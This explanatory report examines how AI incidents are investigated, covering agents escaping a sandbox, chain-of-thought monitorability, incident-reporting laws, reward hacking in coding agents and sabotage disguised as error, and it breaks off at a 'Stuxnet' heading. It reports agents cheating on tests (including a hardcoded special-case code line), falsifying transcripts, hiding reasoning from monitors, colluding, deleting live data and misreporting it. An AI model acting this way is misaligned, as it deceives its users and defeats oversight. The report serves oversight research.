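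Newer models may also write down less of their reasoning. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card (the developer's safety report) for GPT-6 Astra, which describes a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors can judge the model's behaviour from its chain of thought. The decrease is relative to earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol. Forkast reports that Astra uses recurrent depth, a design that lets a model do more computation internally before it writes anything. It also reports that a measure of models' control over their chain of thought rose from 16.1% for Sol to 60.9% for Astra. A model with more control could more easily leave something out.

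OpenAI found that Astra could evade its monitors, but mostly in tests that instructed it to. According to OpenAI's system card, Astra is less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. OpenAI saw no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking reasoning, and it suggests that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. If so, a long operation like the PyPI upload, which took almost 1,900 actions, would probably still leave a written trail, but a single bad line of code might not.

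Without the chain of thought, investigators would lose a way to check their suspicions. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* argues that they also need it to form those suspicions. Even a perfect monitor that answered yes-or-no questions would not have prompted anyone to ask whether Opus 4.5 had mistaken a search result for an attack. Resampling would still work on a model that didn't write down its reasoning, but investigators would have to guess which parts of the transcript to change.

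## Who investigates AI incidents, with what access and under what law

The company that made a model usually holds the best evidence of why the model acted as it did, and outsiders normally see it only on terms the company accepts. Air-accident investigators have more power over evidence. Under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the treaty on civil aviation, the country where an aircraft crashes opens an investigation to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame, and the lead investigator controls the wreckage and the flight recorders.

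Manufacturers take part in these investigations because they know the aircraft best, but they don't control the report. In June 2024 the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) stopped sharing information with Boeing from its investigation of a panel that had blown out of a 737 in flight, because Boeing had discussed unpublished details with reporters.

AI incidents have no equivalent of the NTSB. By June 2026, AI Investigations, a website for people who look into such incidents, had written up three cases, including MJ Rathbun's attack on the matplotlib maintainer. It found that nobody had conducted or published a formal investigation of any of them. In one of the cases, from July 2025, an agent made by Replit deleted a live database during an explicit freeze on changes, then invented records and wrongly claimed that the deletion could not be reversed.

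### The terms of the inquiry at OpenAI

METR and Redwood Research staff carried out the best-known outside investigation so far, after the Hugging Face intrusion. Three days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, Fortune (2026) reported that Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt had posted 13 points that needed explaining, including whether the two models had colluded. By 29 July, Greenblatt and two METR employees had an agreement with OpenAI to investigate.

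OpenAI set the period as 26 June to 13 July, which left out the message boards that agents had used during training since May and the agents' later attacks on OpenAI's own systems. The two sides agreed on seven questions, including, at OpenAI's request, whether the hacking test itself had contributed to the behaviour. They excluded three questions that METR had wanted such investigations to answer: whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

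The investigators could not run the main model and had no direct access to OpenAI's systems, so they had to ask the company for data. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report. It limited them to 30 direct quotations from the agents' chains of thought, compared with more than 100 in their private version, and removed some details of how it had trained the main model. According to Wijk and colleagues, OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it.

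The original plan was for two days on site. OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts, and the full message board arrived late on the final day. The investigators wrote in their first draft that they could not draw confident conclusions. OpenAI then invited them back twice, for two days each time.

The extra time changed the findings considerably. Until the third visit, which came after the inquiry was due to end, the investigators thought "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects. It was an agent's name, and usually referred to one of the main coordinators. On that visit they also learned that agents had successfully falsified entries in their own transcripts.

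### Whether it was independent

Critics of the arrangement argue that an inquiry is not independent if the company under investigation sets its limits, edits its report and decides whether to invite the same people next time. In a letter of 9 September, the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026) raised some of these concerns with OpenAI, asked whether it had denied the investigators any information, and called for mandatory independent audits. The office also cited researchers who had found nearly 20,000 posts on an abandoned German website, written over several weeks by agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. If those agents were OpenAI's, the excluded question about a wider pattern was important.

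Wijk and colleagues took no payment but accepted free use of GPT-5.6 Sol worth about $400,000. They acknowledge that their wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in influenced their drafting and redactions. But they stand by their conclusions, and they credit OpenAI with answering their questions openly and sharing more data when asked. Platformer points out that no law required OpenAI to publish this much detail.

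The critics are right that the inquiry fell well short of the standard in aviation. This is a bigger problem for what the report omits than for what it includes, because the investigators checked how complete their main data were and published findings that embarrassed OpenAI. The report doesn't mention earlier or later incidents, but that isn't evidence that there were none. Investigators would worry less about discouraging cooperation if companies had to let them in.

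### What a full inquiry would need

METR had set out its proposal on 28 July, the day before the agreement, and The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* summarises it. Companies would keep a systematic record of incidents, and independent researchers would lead or closely review investigations of the worst ones. Investigators would first establish what happened, including how the agents' reasoning developed and whether the agents deceived anyone. They would then look for the cause in training and assess whether the developer's planned fix would work.

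The table compares the access METR says this would take with what it got at OpenAI and what Anthropic has promised it.

| Access | At OpenAI | Announced by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Running the models involved | GPT-5.6 Sol only, about 5% of the agents | Not specified |
| Complete transcripts | About 1,300, covering a bit over 90% of activity on the message board | Yes, including from outside the period of the incidents |
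| Interviews with staff | Nine researchers | Yes, and staff may share confidential information |
| Searching the training data for similar behaviour | No | Not specified |
| Retraining a model without some of its data, to see whether the behaviour disappears | No | Not specified |

METR says retraining is helpful for the most thorough investigations. It accepts that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could give the public the basic facts sooner. In aviation, Annex 13 similarly calls for a preliminary report within 30 days and a final one within a year if possible.

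Anthropic announced its agreement with METR in September 2026. It runs for eight weeks, and both sides can agree to extend it. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs. These terms are better than OpenAI's, particularly because METR can look for related incidents that Anthropic did not select. METR's list of updates to early November includes no findings from the investigation, but it also omits the August report on OpenAI, so it is only weak evidence that METR has published none.

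METR's other published work on Anthropic shows how much the terms can vary. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. The reviewers expect different terms in future. In November, METR (2026) published a summary of its tests of Claude Mythos 5.2. METR drafted the summary, Anthropic could edit it, and METR then approved the final text.

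A statement that a company redacted nothing is useful, but it doesn't show whether the reviewers wrote more cautiously because they knew the company could redact their text.

In the AISI incident, AISI, a government body, held the transcripts because it ran the tests, but only Anthropic had the model's full reasoning. In October, Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) appeared alongside an independent report on AISI's website. Accounts from two organisations with different interests are a useful check, but they were possible here only because the developer had not run the tests itself.

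### When a company must report an incident

Reporting laws can force a company to tell a government about an incident, even if the company would never have invited investigators in. Four sets of rules are the most relevant to AI developers as of December 2026.

| Rule | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73, for high-risk systems | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights | 15 days after learning of the incident, 10 for a death, 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authorities |
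| EU AI Act, Article 55, and its Code of Practice, for the most capable general-purpose models | Similar harms, and serious cybersecurity breaches | Under the Code, 2 to 15 days after learning that the model was involved, with 5 for cybersecurity breaches | The European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026 | Death or injury from loss of control of a model or from theft of its weights; catastrophic harm; some deception of the developer by a model | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services, or a suitable public authority in the 24-hour cases |
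| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Close to California's | 72 hours after determining that an incident occurred | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |

The public does not normally see these reports. California exempts them from its public-records law, although the Office of Emergency Services must publish anonymised annual summaries from 2027.

Article 73 contains the rule most similar to protecting a crash site. Before informing the authorities, a provider may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. But the website AI Investigations notes that the article doesn't specify how to conduct the investigation it requires. The AI Investigations guide warns that stopping an agent can destroy evidence, and recommends first revoking its credentials, then disconnecting it, then suspending it, and shutting it down only as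 a last resort.

Article 73 of the EU AI Act will probably cover few incidents for now, because it applies only to high-risk systems and the EU has postponed the main rules for those systems.

The Hugging Face intrusion fell outside California's law, according to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. KQED reports that the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. KQED's account omits the requirement that a company also report a model that deceives it in order to subvert its controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe. The exclusion is part of this requirement and covers evaluations designed to elicit such deception.

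ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, so the exclusion might not have applied. OpenAI could still argue that its agents were trying to fool an automated scorer and did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. To apply this reporting trigger, a company has to know what its model was trying to do, so it may have to investigate that before it can tell whether it has anything to report.

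The EU's Code of Practice fits the case better, since it covers cyberattacks that involve a signatory's model. OpenAI signed the Code and learned on 20 July that its agents were responsible, so a five-day deadline would have expired on 25 July. But the AI Act exempts research and testing on models before they reach the market. The main model in the attack was never released, while GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers think the exemption puts such tests outside the Act.

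Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents about general-purpose models, evaluate the models itself and appoint independent experts to help. It can also restrict a model's sale and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, possibly that month.

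If it does, the Commission will have much stronger powers than METR had. But it can also impose fines, which will give companies a reason to volunteer as little information as possible. Aviation reduces this problem by separating safety investigations from punishment, and American law prohibits using the NTSB's accident reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages.

### Evidence and causation in court

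An injured person who sues an AI company may need evidence that only the company has. The EU's new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) addresses this problem for products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. A claimant still has to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but the directive helps in several ways:

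- If the claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence that it holds. The order must be proportionate and protect trade secrets.
- If the company fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective.
- If the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that such a defect typically causes, the court presumes that the defect caused the damage.
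- If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult after disclosure, the claimant need only show that a defect, a causal link or both are likely. The court then presumes whichever of these the claimant could not prove.

The company can rebut any of these presumptions. Suppose a health app advises someone to take ten times the correct dose of a drug, and the person is poisoned. The court could order the company to disclose the conversation. If the judge found the app defective, the court would presume under the third rule that the defect caused the poisoning, because overdoses typically cause poisoning. The claimant would not have to explain how the model arrived at the wrong dose.

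Only individuals can claim under the directive, and it excludes data used for professional purposes. Neither PocketOS, which would want to recover the cost of its deleted database, nor Hugging Face could use it. The directive covers medically recognised psychological harm but not a slight change in someone's political opinions. The disclosure rule covers only evidence that the company has, so if a provider had lawfully deleted its logs, the claimant might have to rely on the rule about excessive difficulty.

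In *Liability for AI Agents*, Herbosch (2025) argues that liability law needs adjustments for AI, not a complete overhaul. He compares the difficulty of proving that an AI caused harm to medical malpractice cases, where it is often uncertain whether better treatment would have saved the patient. The comparison works well for the health app, which involves one patient, one piece of advice and usually a record of both. It works much less well when a model may have slightly affected millions of people, because a court would struggle to identify which of them it had harmed.

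### What incident databases cannot record

The AI Incident Database collects cases that people submit, mostly from news coverage, and groups reports of the same event into one entry. The OECD's monitor also draws on the news. Both are useful for finding similar cases, but they include a harm only if someone noticed it, connected it to AI and made it public. KQED reported in July that OpenAI and Anthropic were the only leading developers that had disclosed containment failures, and cautioned that other companies may have had them too.

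The OECD's common reporting framework, published in 2025, is a form for describing incidents, with 29 criteria meant to make reports from different countries comparable. A company could use it to report facts that journalists don't know, but it is voluntary, and AI Investigations points out that it doesn't explain how to establish those facts.

Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system in which American pilots and air traffic controllers can report events that nearly caused an accident, with some protection from penalties. AI companies have plenty of comparable material. According to The Decoder, METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 drew on extensive non-public information from four companies and documented 44 cases in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Many cases of reward hacking would probably appear only in a collection that includes near misses,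 because a model that cheats on an internal test may harm nobody.

Other failures would be hard to record correctly even if companies reported everything they noticed. A database might list a bug that an AI planted deliberately as an ordinary software fault, or leave it out because nobody suspected an AI. It might record collusion between two models as one model's error if investigators never examined the second model.

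The OECD's definition of an incident includes a circumstance or a series of events, so people could in principle use its reporting form for a slow change in opinion or a gradual loss of human control. But they would have to say which system was responsible, when the harm began and whom it affected, and that may be impossible for harms like these.

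## Why reward hacking shows in transcripts but is hard to trace in products

Coding models learn largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and training strengthens whatever it did in the attempts that scored well. People can't grade millions of attempts, so software does it. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) describes the usual method. The developer takes a bug that programmers have already fixed in a public project and gives the model the code from before the fix. The developer then checks the model's code with tests that the old code fails and the fixed code passes.

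Passing the tests is a proxy for the real goal, which is a correct repair. A model can also pass by deleting the tests, by recognising a test's inputs and returning the expected answer, or by finding the original fix somewhere on the machine. Training rewards these shortcuts as much as it rewards a correct repair, so a model that finds them often enough will learn to look for them.

### From a failing test to a shipped defect

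Suppose a payments company has a function that divides a bill among several people. It rounds each share to the nearest penny, so £100 split three ways gives three shares of £33.33, and a penny goes missing. A developer asks a coding agent to make the shares always add up to the bill. One test checks that £100 split three ways gives £33.34, £33.33 and £33.33. After two failed attempts, the agent adds this line:

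`if total == 100 and people == 3: return [33.34, 33.33, 33.33]`

The test now passes, but the function still rounds all other bills the old way. It splits £200 three ways into shares of £66.67, which add up to £200.01. Four months later, a customer complains that its accounts don't balance.

| Step | Record | Likely to exist four months later? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer asks for the repair | Ticket in the company's task tracker, prompt in the transcript | The ticket, yes. The prompt, only if someone kept the transcript |
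| Two honest attempts fail | Transcript | Only if someone kept it |
| Agent adds the special case | New line in the change history, reasoning in the transcript | The line, yes. The reasoning, only if someone kept the transcript |
| Agent reports that it has fixed the rounding | Transcript, often also the description of the change | Usually |
| Reviewer approves the change | Reviewer's name, time and comments | Yes |
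| Software miscalculates bills | Invoices, version number of the software | Yes |

The records most likely to disappear are the ones that explain why the agent wrote the line.

### What an investigator can prove at the time

Cheating is often easy to prove while the transcript exists. Git, the system most programmers use to track changes, stores a snapshot of the whole project with each saved change, or commit, so anyone can compare a test before and after the agent worked on it. Gui notes that deleting a branch or going back to an older version leaves the later snapshots in storage until a clean-up removes them. An investigator who looks before then may recover even a commit the agent tried to undo.

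The altered code can be incriminating by itself when there are few honest reasons to write it. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) gives several examples from models told not to modify tests. Claude Sonnet 3.7 reversed a check so that it required two things to be the same instead of different. GPT-5 left the tests alone but created a type of object that counts as equal to any text, so that contradictory checks would both pass.

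A model may also state its plan in its reasoning. Gui asked DeepSeek V4.1 Flash to fix a bug in the Linux kernel, after removing every trace of the real fix from the machine and blocking internet access. The model wrote that this looked like a benchmark and that the fix might still be in Git's storage. It searched there, tried to reach the internet, and then searched the whole disk for another copy of the code.

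In the cybersecurity tests described in AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, models often cheated without mentioning it in their chains of thought. When asked afterwards, they described what they had done as wrong less than half the time. A model's actions are therefore better evidence than its admissions, and researchers can design tests to record those actions. In *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, Roth, Bercovich and Efroni (2026) put each task's solution and tests in a folder with a note saying that they were for checking submissions, and monitoring software logged every access to those files.

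Rerunning the task under different conditions can help explain the behaviour. Zhong and colleagues gave models a way to stop and ask for human help when a task was faulty. On one set of tasks, the cheating rate fell from 54% to 9% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and from 49% to 12% for OpenAI's o3. Much of their cheating seems to have happened because they had no accepted way to give up. The option made much less difference for Claude Opus 4.1.

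Intent is still harder to prove than the act. In one task, Opus 4.1 had to make a program use a new database setting in place of an old one, but the researchers had altered a test so that it passed only if the old setting took priority. The model gave the old setting priority and said this preserved compatibility with existing users. An automated monitor accepted the explanation. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model had invented an excuse or misunderstood the task. Their monitors caught 86–89% of cheating on short problems but only 42–65% on larger projects like this one.

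### How often models cheat

*ImpossibleBench* takes ordinary coding tasks and changes the tests to contradict the written instructions. A model that follows the instructions must fail the tests, so every pass is a cheat, though not necessarily a deliberate one. On tasks from real software projects, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time when one expected answer was wrong and 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On short problems with one wrong expected answer, it passed 2.9% of the time.

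How often a model cheats depends heavily on the wording of the prompt. On short problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time under a loose prompt and 1% of the time when the prompt told it to stop and explain if a test was wrong.

Newer models still cheat, but how often depends on the test. Roth and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5, GLM-5.2, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3 each cheated on 78–100% of the *ImpossibleBench* tasks. On EvilGenie, another test of reward hacking, the same four cheated at most 2% of the time. Roth and colleagues' own test, with the planted folder, gave rates in between. The table shows how often models accessed the planted files across 89 tasks.

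| Model | No warning | Told to avoid unintended solutions | Told not to read the folder |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 0% |
| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 16.3% |

These figures leave out any cheating that didn't involve the planted files. They also include some fairly open behaviour. In one run without a warning, Opus 5 told the user it had read the reference solution and offered to redo the work without it.

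Other tests vary just as widely. In *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 cheated most often (76.1%) and Kimi K2.5 least often (20.8%). *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports rates from zero to 13.9%. The Decoder reports a range of 7.8% to 14.1% in AISI's tests. Because the results depend so much on the task and the prompt, none of these figures is a good estimate of how often an agent cheats at an ordinary company.

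Cheating can also distort measurements of a model's abilities. In June, METR (2026) tried to estimate the length of software tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol completes half the time, measured by how long they take a human expert. The estimate was about 11 hours if cheating counted as failure and more than 270 hours if it counted as success. METR considered neither figure a robust measurement.

The 44 incidents in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* include cheating and other acts against users' intentions. According to METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, 18 came from METR's own tests, 24 from public documents and two from companies that shared them anonymously. In 25 incidents the agent both exceeded its task and deceived someone, and in five it took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review.

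The count of 44 is not a rate. METR included only the most interesting of the more than 100 cheating solutions it found in its tests. Of the 24 public incidents, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, which may reflect both how much Anthropic publishes and how its models behave. METR's closest figure to a rate is 16%, the share of successful runs on the hardest tasks that involved cheating, according to Secure AI Now's *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes its figure as a minimum.

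No agent in the 44 incidents effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from a log, and METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught all 44. But an incident in which an agent had erased the evidence would have been less likely to enter the collection. In July, OpenAI's agents did falsify entries in their own transcripts while cheating on ExploitGym.

### Whether training removes the cheating or only the admission

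A developer can respond to visible cheating by closing the loopholes in its training tasks, or by penalising the model whenever a monitor catches it cheating. But penalties may teach the model to hide its cheating from the monitor instead of stopping.

In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model during training when its chain of thought revealed an intention to cheat. Mild pressure improved its behaviour. Under stronger pressure, the model kept cheating at a significant rate but stopped revealing its intention.

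METR found the overt cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol somewhat reassuring because OpenAI had refrained from training against the chain of thought, so the bad behaviour was still easy to see. METR said it might worry more about a future model that showed much less of this behaviour, because that model might have learned to evade detection.

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Astra, OpenAI's next major model, received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. It also reports that Astra is less likely to put incriminating information in its chain of thought. If the flags depended partly on the chain of thought, Astra's behaviour may have improved less than the drop in flags suggests.

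Suppose an older model cheats in 100 of 1,000 runs and reveals its plan in 80 of them. A newer model cheats in 50 of 1,000 runs and reveals its plan in 10. A monitor that relied on the stated plans would show an eightfold drop in cheating, when cheating had only halved. Undetected cases would have doubled, from 20 to 40.

Tests that count actions avoid this problem. OpenAI gave Sol and Astra difficult or impossible tasks and checked whether they went beyond the authorised target. Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra never did. Gui found no clear cheating by Claude Opus 4.8 in 60 runs, although nearly every other model in the study tried to find the answer. If the runs were independent, that result would be consistent with a true cheating rate of up to about 5%.

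These results are fairly good evidence that training can reduce the behaviour itself, but the reduction may not carry over to other situations. For instance, Opus 5 opened the planted files in nearly a third of unwarned runs. A model may also behave better because it recognises a test, a limitation OpenAI acknowledges in Astra's results. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5 did, but a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

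Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that the model is less likely than earlier ones to claim falsely that it has finished a task. But the model is also among the best Anthropic has tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning, which the company treats as weak evidence that it may be harder to monitor.

### Four months later

At the payments company, an engineer investigating the complaint would start with the line that rounds each share. A person wrote that line years before the company started using the agent, and Git's line-by-line history would list that person as the author. The agent's line is correct for the one bill it covers, but it kept the test from showing that the repair had failed.

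This makes causation hard to prove. The rounding error would have existed without the agent, so the shortcut is at most a but-for cause of errors after the supposed repair. Even for those errors, the company would have to show that someone would have fixed the function sooner if the agent had failed openly. The reviewer who approved the line could also have prevented them.

If the engineer notices the special case, it is a strong clue because it repeats the test's exact numbers. Most bugs offer nothing so distinctive. Code that passes its tests and fails elsewhere may just be incomplete, and *Countdown-Code* (2026) warns that passing visible tests while failing hidden ones is not by itself evidence of reward hacking. Suppose one in 50 defects in an agent's code comes from a shortcut:

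- If failing outside the tested cases is twice as likely with a shortcut as with an ordinary bug, finding such a failure raises the probability of a shortcut from 2% to about 4%.
- If copying a test's exact numbers into the program is 200 times as likely with a shortcut, finding that raises the probability to about 80%.

The engineer may also struggle to show that an AI wrote the line. Some coding agents add a note to each commit naming themselves as co-author, but developers can turn this off, and code pasted from a chat window won't have the note. The note also covers the whole commit, which may include a person's edits. If a colleague later reformats the file, Git's line history may show the colleague's name instead. Many teams combine several commits into one before adding them to the main version, which can remove the record of the intermediate steps.

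A better authorship record would list the exact model version and a session number for each group of lines, with a hash of the transcript. The engineer could then find the session and check that nobody had altered its transcript. If the company and the provider had both deleted the transcript, the engineer could still identify the model but couldn't find out why it wrote the line.

Even with simple labels, a company could compare the defect rates of labelled and unlabelled commits. It would have to account for differences in the work, since agents might be given the hardest or the easiest tasks, which would raise or lower their defect rates. The comparison would not show which defects came from shortcuts.

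No one appears to have publicly documented tracing harm from a released product to a coding agent's reward hacking. Zhong and colleagues cite a developer who complained that an AI assistant had "just casually deleted my test file", but that developer noticed the deletion. The Hugging Face intrusion did harm, but it began in a test whose transcripts OpenAI had kept.

The closest example of reward hacking in a released product is probably the GPT-4o update that flattered users. OpenAI suspected several changes, including an extra training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Those ratings are a proxy for good answers, and flattery can raise them.

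The lack of a documented case is weak evidence about how common such harm is, because an untraced shortcut would look like an ordinary bug. A company that keeps its agents' transcripts would have the best chance of finding such a shortcut. It could search them for altered or special-cased tests, then check which of those changes are still in its product.

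## Sabotage, open and disguised as error

Sabotage can be open, or it can pass for an ordinary error. Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 includes both in its definition, which counts tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions as sabotage if it makes a later catastrophe more likely, even if the model did it inadvertently. That suits a company adding up its total risk, but someone investigating a particular harm still has to separate deliberate damage from mistakes. An open act usually leaves only the reason in doubt, but when a piece of work is just slightly bad, nobody may realise that there is anything to investigate.

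### Open destruction

In July 2026, Claude Opus 5 destroyed a developer's live database after mistaking it for a test copy. Antipov (2026) reports that backups saved only part of the data. The article's headline, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»* ("The database is destroyed. I am to blame"), is the agent's own admission.

Four of the five questions have easy answers here. An AI acted, it was Opus 5, it was working for the developer, and the deletion destroyed the data. The best evidence for the fifth, why it acted, would be what it had read before running the command. If nothing in the transcript showed that the database was live, a mistake would be almost the only plausible explanation. If the agent had just read a setting that identified the database as live, an investigator would have to ask why it went ahead.

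The Replit deletion of July 2025 is harder to excuse, because the agent ignored a freeze on changes and then made false statements about what it had done. Together, the disobedience and the false statements are still only weak evidence that the agent meant to destroy anything, though the statements look like a cover-up. When Anthropic tested Opus 4.6, the model occasionally deleted files by accident and sometimes falsified the results of tools that had failed, but Anthropic found no sign of a hidden goal. An agent that makes these errors separately can also delete something by accident and then misreport it.

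Accidents of this kind are common. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, by the data security vendor Cyera, counts 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage without an attacker. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release* is about an agent with access to a production server, and TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'* is about Claude Code, which allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds. A new deletion is therefore much more likely to be another accident than sabotage. A model trying to harm its user would also have good reason to avoid such an obvious method, because the user would probably stop using the model.

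Public accounts can still get the details of an open deletion wrong. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, writes that Anthropic operated Cursor, the agent at PocketOS, but Anthropic only made the model behind it. Smith (2026), in *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds*, writes that the agent used a key for Amazon's cloud, but the token was for Railway. An investigator who relied on these articles could ask the wrong company for logs.

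### Work that is slightly wrong

Anthropic distinguishes between two ways a model could undermine research without destroying anything. In "diffuse sandbagging", the model would often do slightly worse than it could, by writing buggy code, spending too long on experiments or pursuing unpromising ideas. Each act would be simple, but serious damage would take many of them. In "targeted sabotage", the model would make a few well-chosen changes, such as tampering with an important experiment. Anyone who saw the model make such a change would probably recognise it as misaligned, but these changes might be rare enough for everyone to miss.

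Anthropic has published case studies of experimental scenarios in which models covertly changed code and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened next. The researchers knew what honest work would have looked like because they had built the scenarios, but in ordinary use often nobody knows that.

Suppose an AI company asks an agent to analyse 1,000 test runs of a new safety filter. The filter failed in 40 of them. The agent's script leaves out 50 runs that timed out, including 30 of the failures. The analysis therefore shows 10 failures in 950 runs, or about 1%, when the true rate is 4%. The company adopts the filter, and six months later a researcher finds the error.

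| Question | Opus 5's deletion | The flawed analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Did an AI act? | Yes | Probably, if the company labelled the agent's code |
| Which model and instance? | Opus 5, in the session that ran the command | Known only if someone kept the session number |
| On whose behalf? | The developer | The researcher who asked for the analysis |
| For what reason? | Very probably a mistake | Unclear, because an honest mistake would leave the same script |
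| Did the act cause the harm? | Yes, and incomplete backups made it worse | Only if the company would have rejected a filter with a 4% failure rate |

The transcript might show why a model left out runs that timed out, but it might not, because leaving them out is easy and needs no planning. Anthropic accepts that when the context makes an opportunity to underperform obvious, a model might take it without any relevant reasoning, which would leave Anthropic's monitors nothing to detect.

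The error made the filter look better than it was, as a saboteur might want, but this is weak evidence of sabotage. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that this model is sabotaging safety research. A saboteur's errors would all favour weak filters, while honest errors might do so half the time. An error that favours a weak filter is then twice as likely under sabotage, so it raises the probability of sabotage from 0.1% to only about 0.2%.

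A pattern of errors could be much stronger evidence. If ten independent errors all favoured weak filters, the combined likelihood ratio would be 2¹⁰, or 1,024, and the probability of sabotage would be just over 50%. But the errors might not be independent, because a model with a habit of leaving out timed-out runs could make the same honest mistake ten times. Researchers also tend to check disappointing results more carefully than pleasing ones, so they would catch more of the errors that made a filter look bad. The remaining errors would mostly be ones that made filters look good, even if the model was honest.

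### Telling 3% from 2%

Another kind of pattern is a raised fault rate. Suppose 2% of comparable tasks normally contain a serious fault, and a company wants to know whether a new model's rate is 3%. It has to choose how often it is willing to be wrong. By convention, the test should give a false alarm no more than 5% of the time if the rates are the same (the significance level), and should detect a real difference 80% of the time (the power). For two groups of equal size, the number of tasks needed in each is approximately:

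*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to 5% significance and 80% power. The rest of the calculation is as follows:

1. (1.96 + 0.84)² is 7.84.
2. The variation within the two groups is 0.02 × 0.98 + 0.03 × 0.97 = 0.0487.
3. The squared difference between the rates is 0.01² = 0.0001.
4. *n* is therefore 7.84 × 0.0487 / 0.0001, or about 3,800 tasks in each group.

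With 3,800 tasks in each group, the company would expect about 76 faults in the comparison group and 114 from the new model. A larger effect would take far fewer tasks to find, and about 135 in each group would be enough to tell a 10% fault rate from a 2% one.

Even a clear result would not show which faults were planted. If sabotage explained the whole difference, it would account for 38 of the 114 faults, so any given fault would have only a one-in-three chance of being deliberate. The difference may also have arisen because the new model is worse at this kind of work.

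### What breaks the comparison

To rule out that last explanation, the company would need a model with the same abilities but no disposition to sabotage, which it has no way to get. An older model differs in both ability and disposition, and another copy of the same model would share any disposition to sabotage. The company could instead compare the model's safety research with its other work. But Anthropic says it is not confident it could detect sandbagging from poor performance in some research areas, because areas differ so much in difficulty and infrastructure.

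The test also works badly if a model causes faults only where they matter. Suppose 1% of tasks are critical and the model plants a fault in 10% of them. Its overall fault rate rises from 2% to about 2.1%, and detecting the difference would take about 315,000 tasks in each group. If the company knew which tasks were critical, it could compare only those, where the fault rates would be about 12% and 2%. About 100 critical tasks in each group would then be enough.

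The company would have to decide which tasks were critical before looking at the faults. If it tested 20 task categories separately for any difference, it would have about a 64% chance of at least one false alarm, assuming the tests were independent.

Finally, the company can count only the faults that someone finds. If reviewers find 40% of them, the observed rates fall to 0.8% and 1.2%, and the company needs about 9,700 tasks in each group instead of 3,800. This assumes that planted faults are as easy to find as ordinary ones. If reviewers never found the planted ones, the two groups would look the same however many tasks the company compared. Rechecking a random sample of finished work would help with tasks that nobody had reviewed, but the recheck would have to be more thorough than the usual review to catch faults that reviewers miss.

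### Stuxnet

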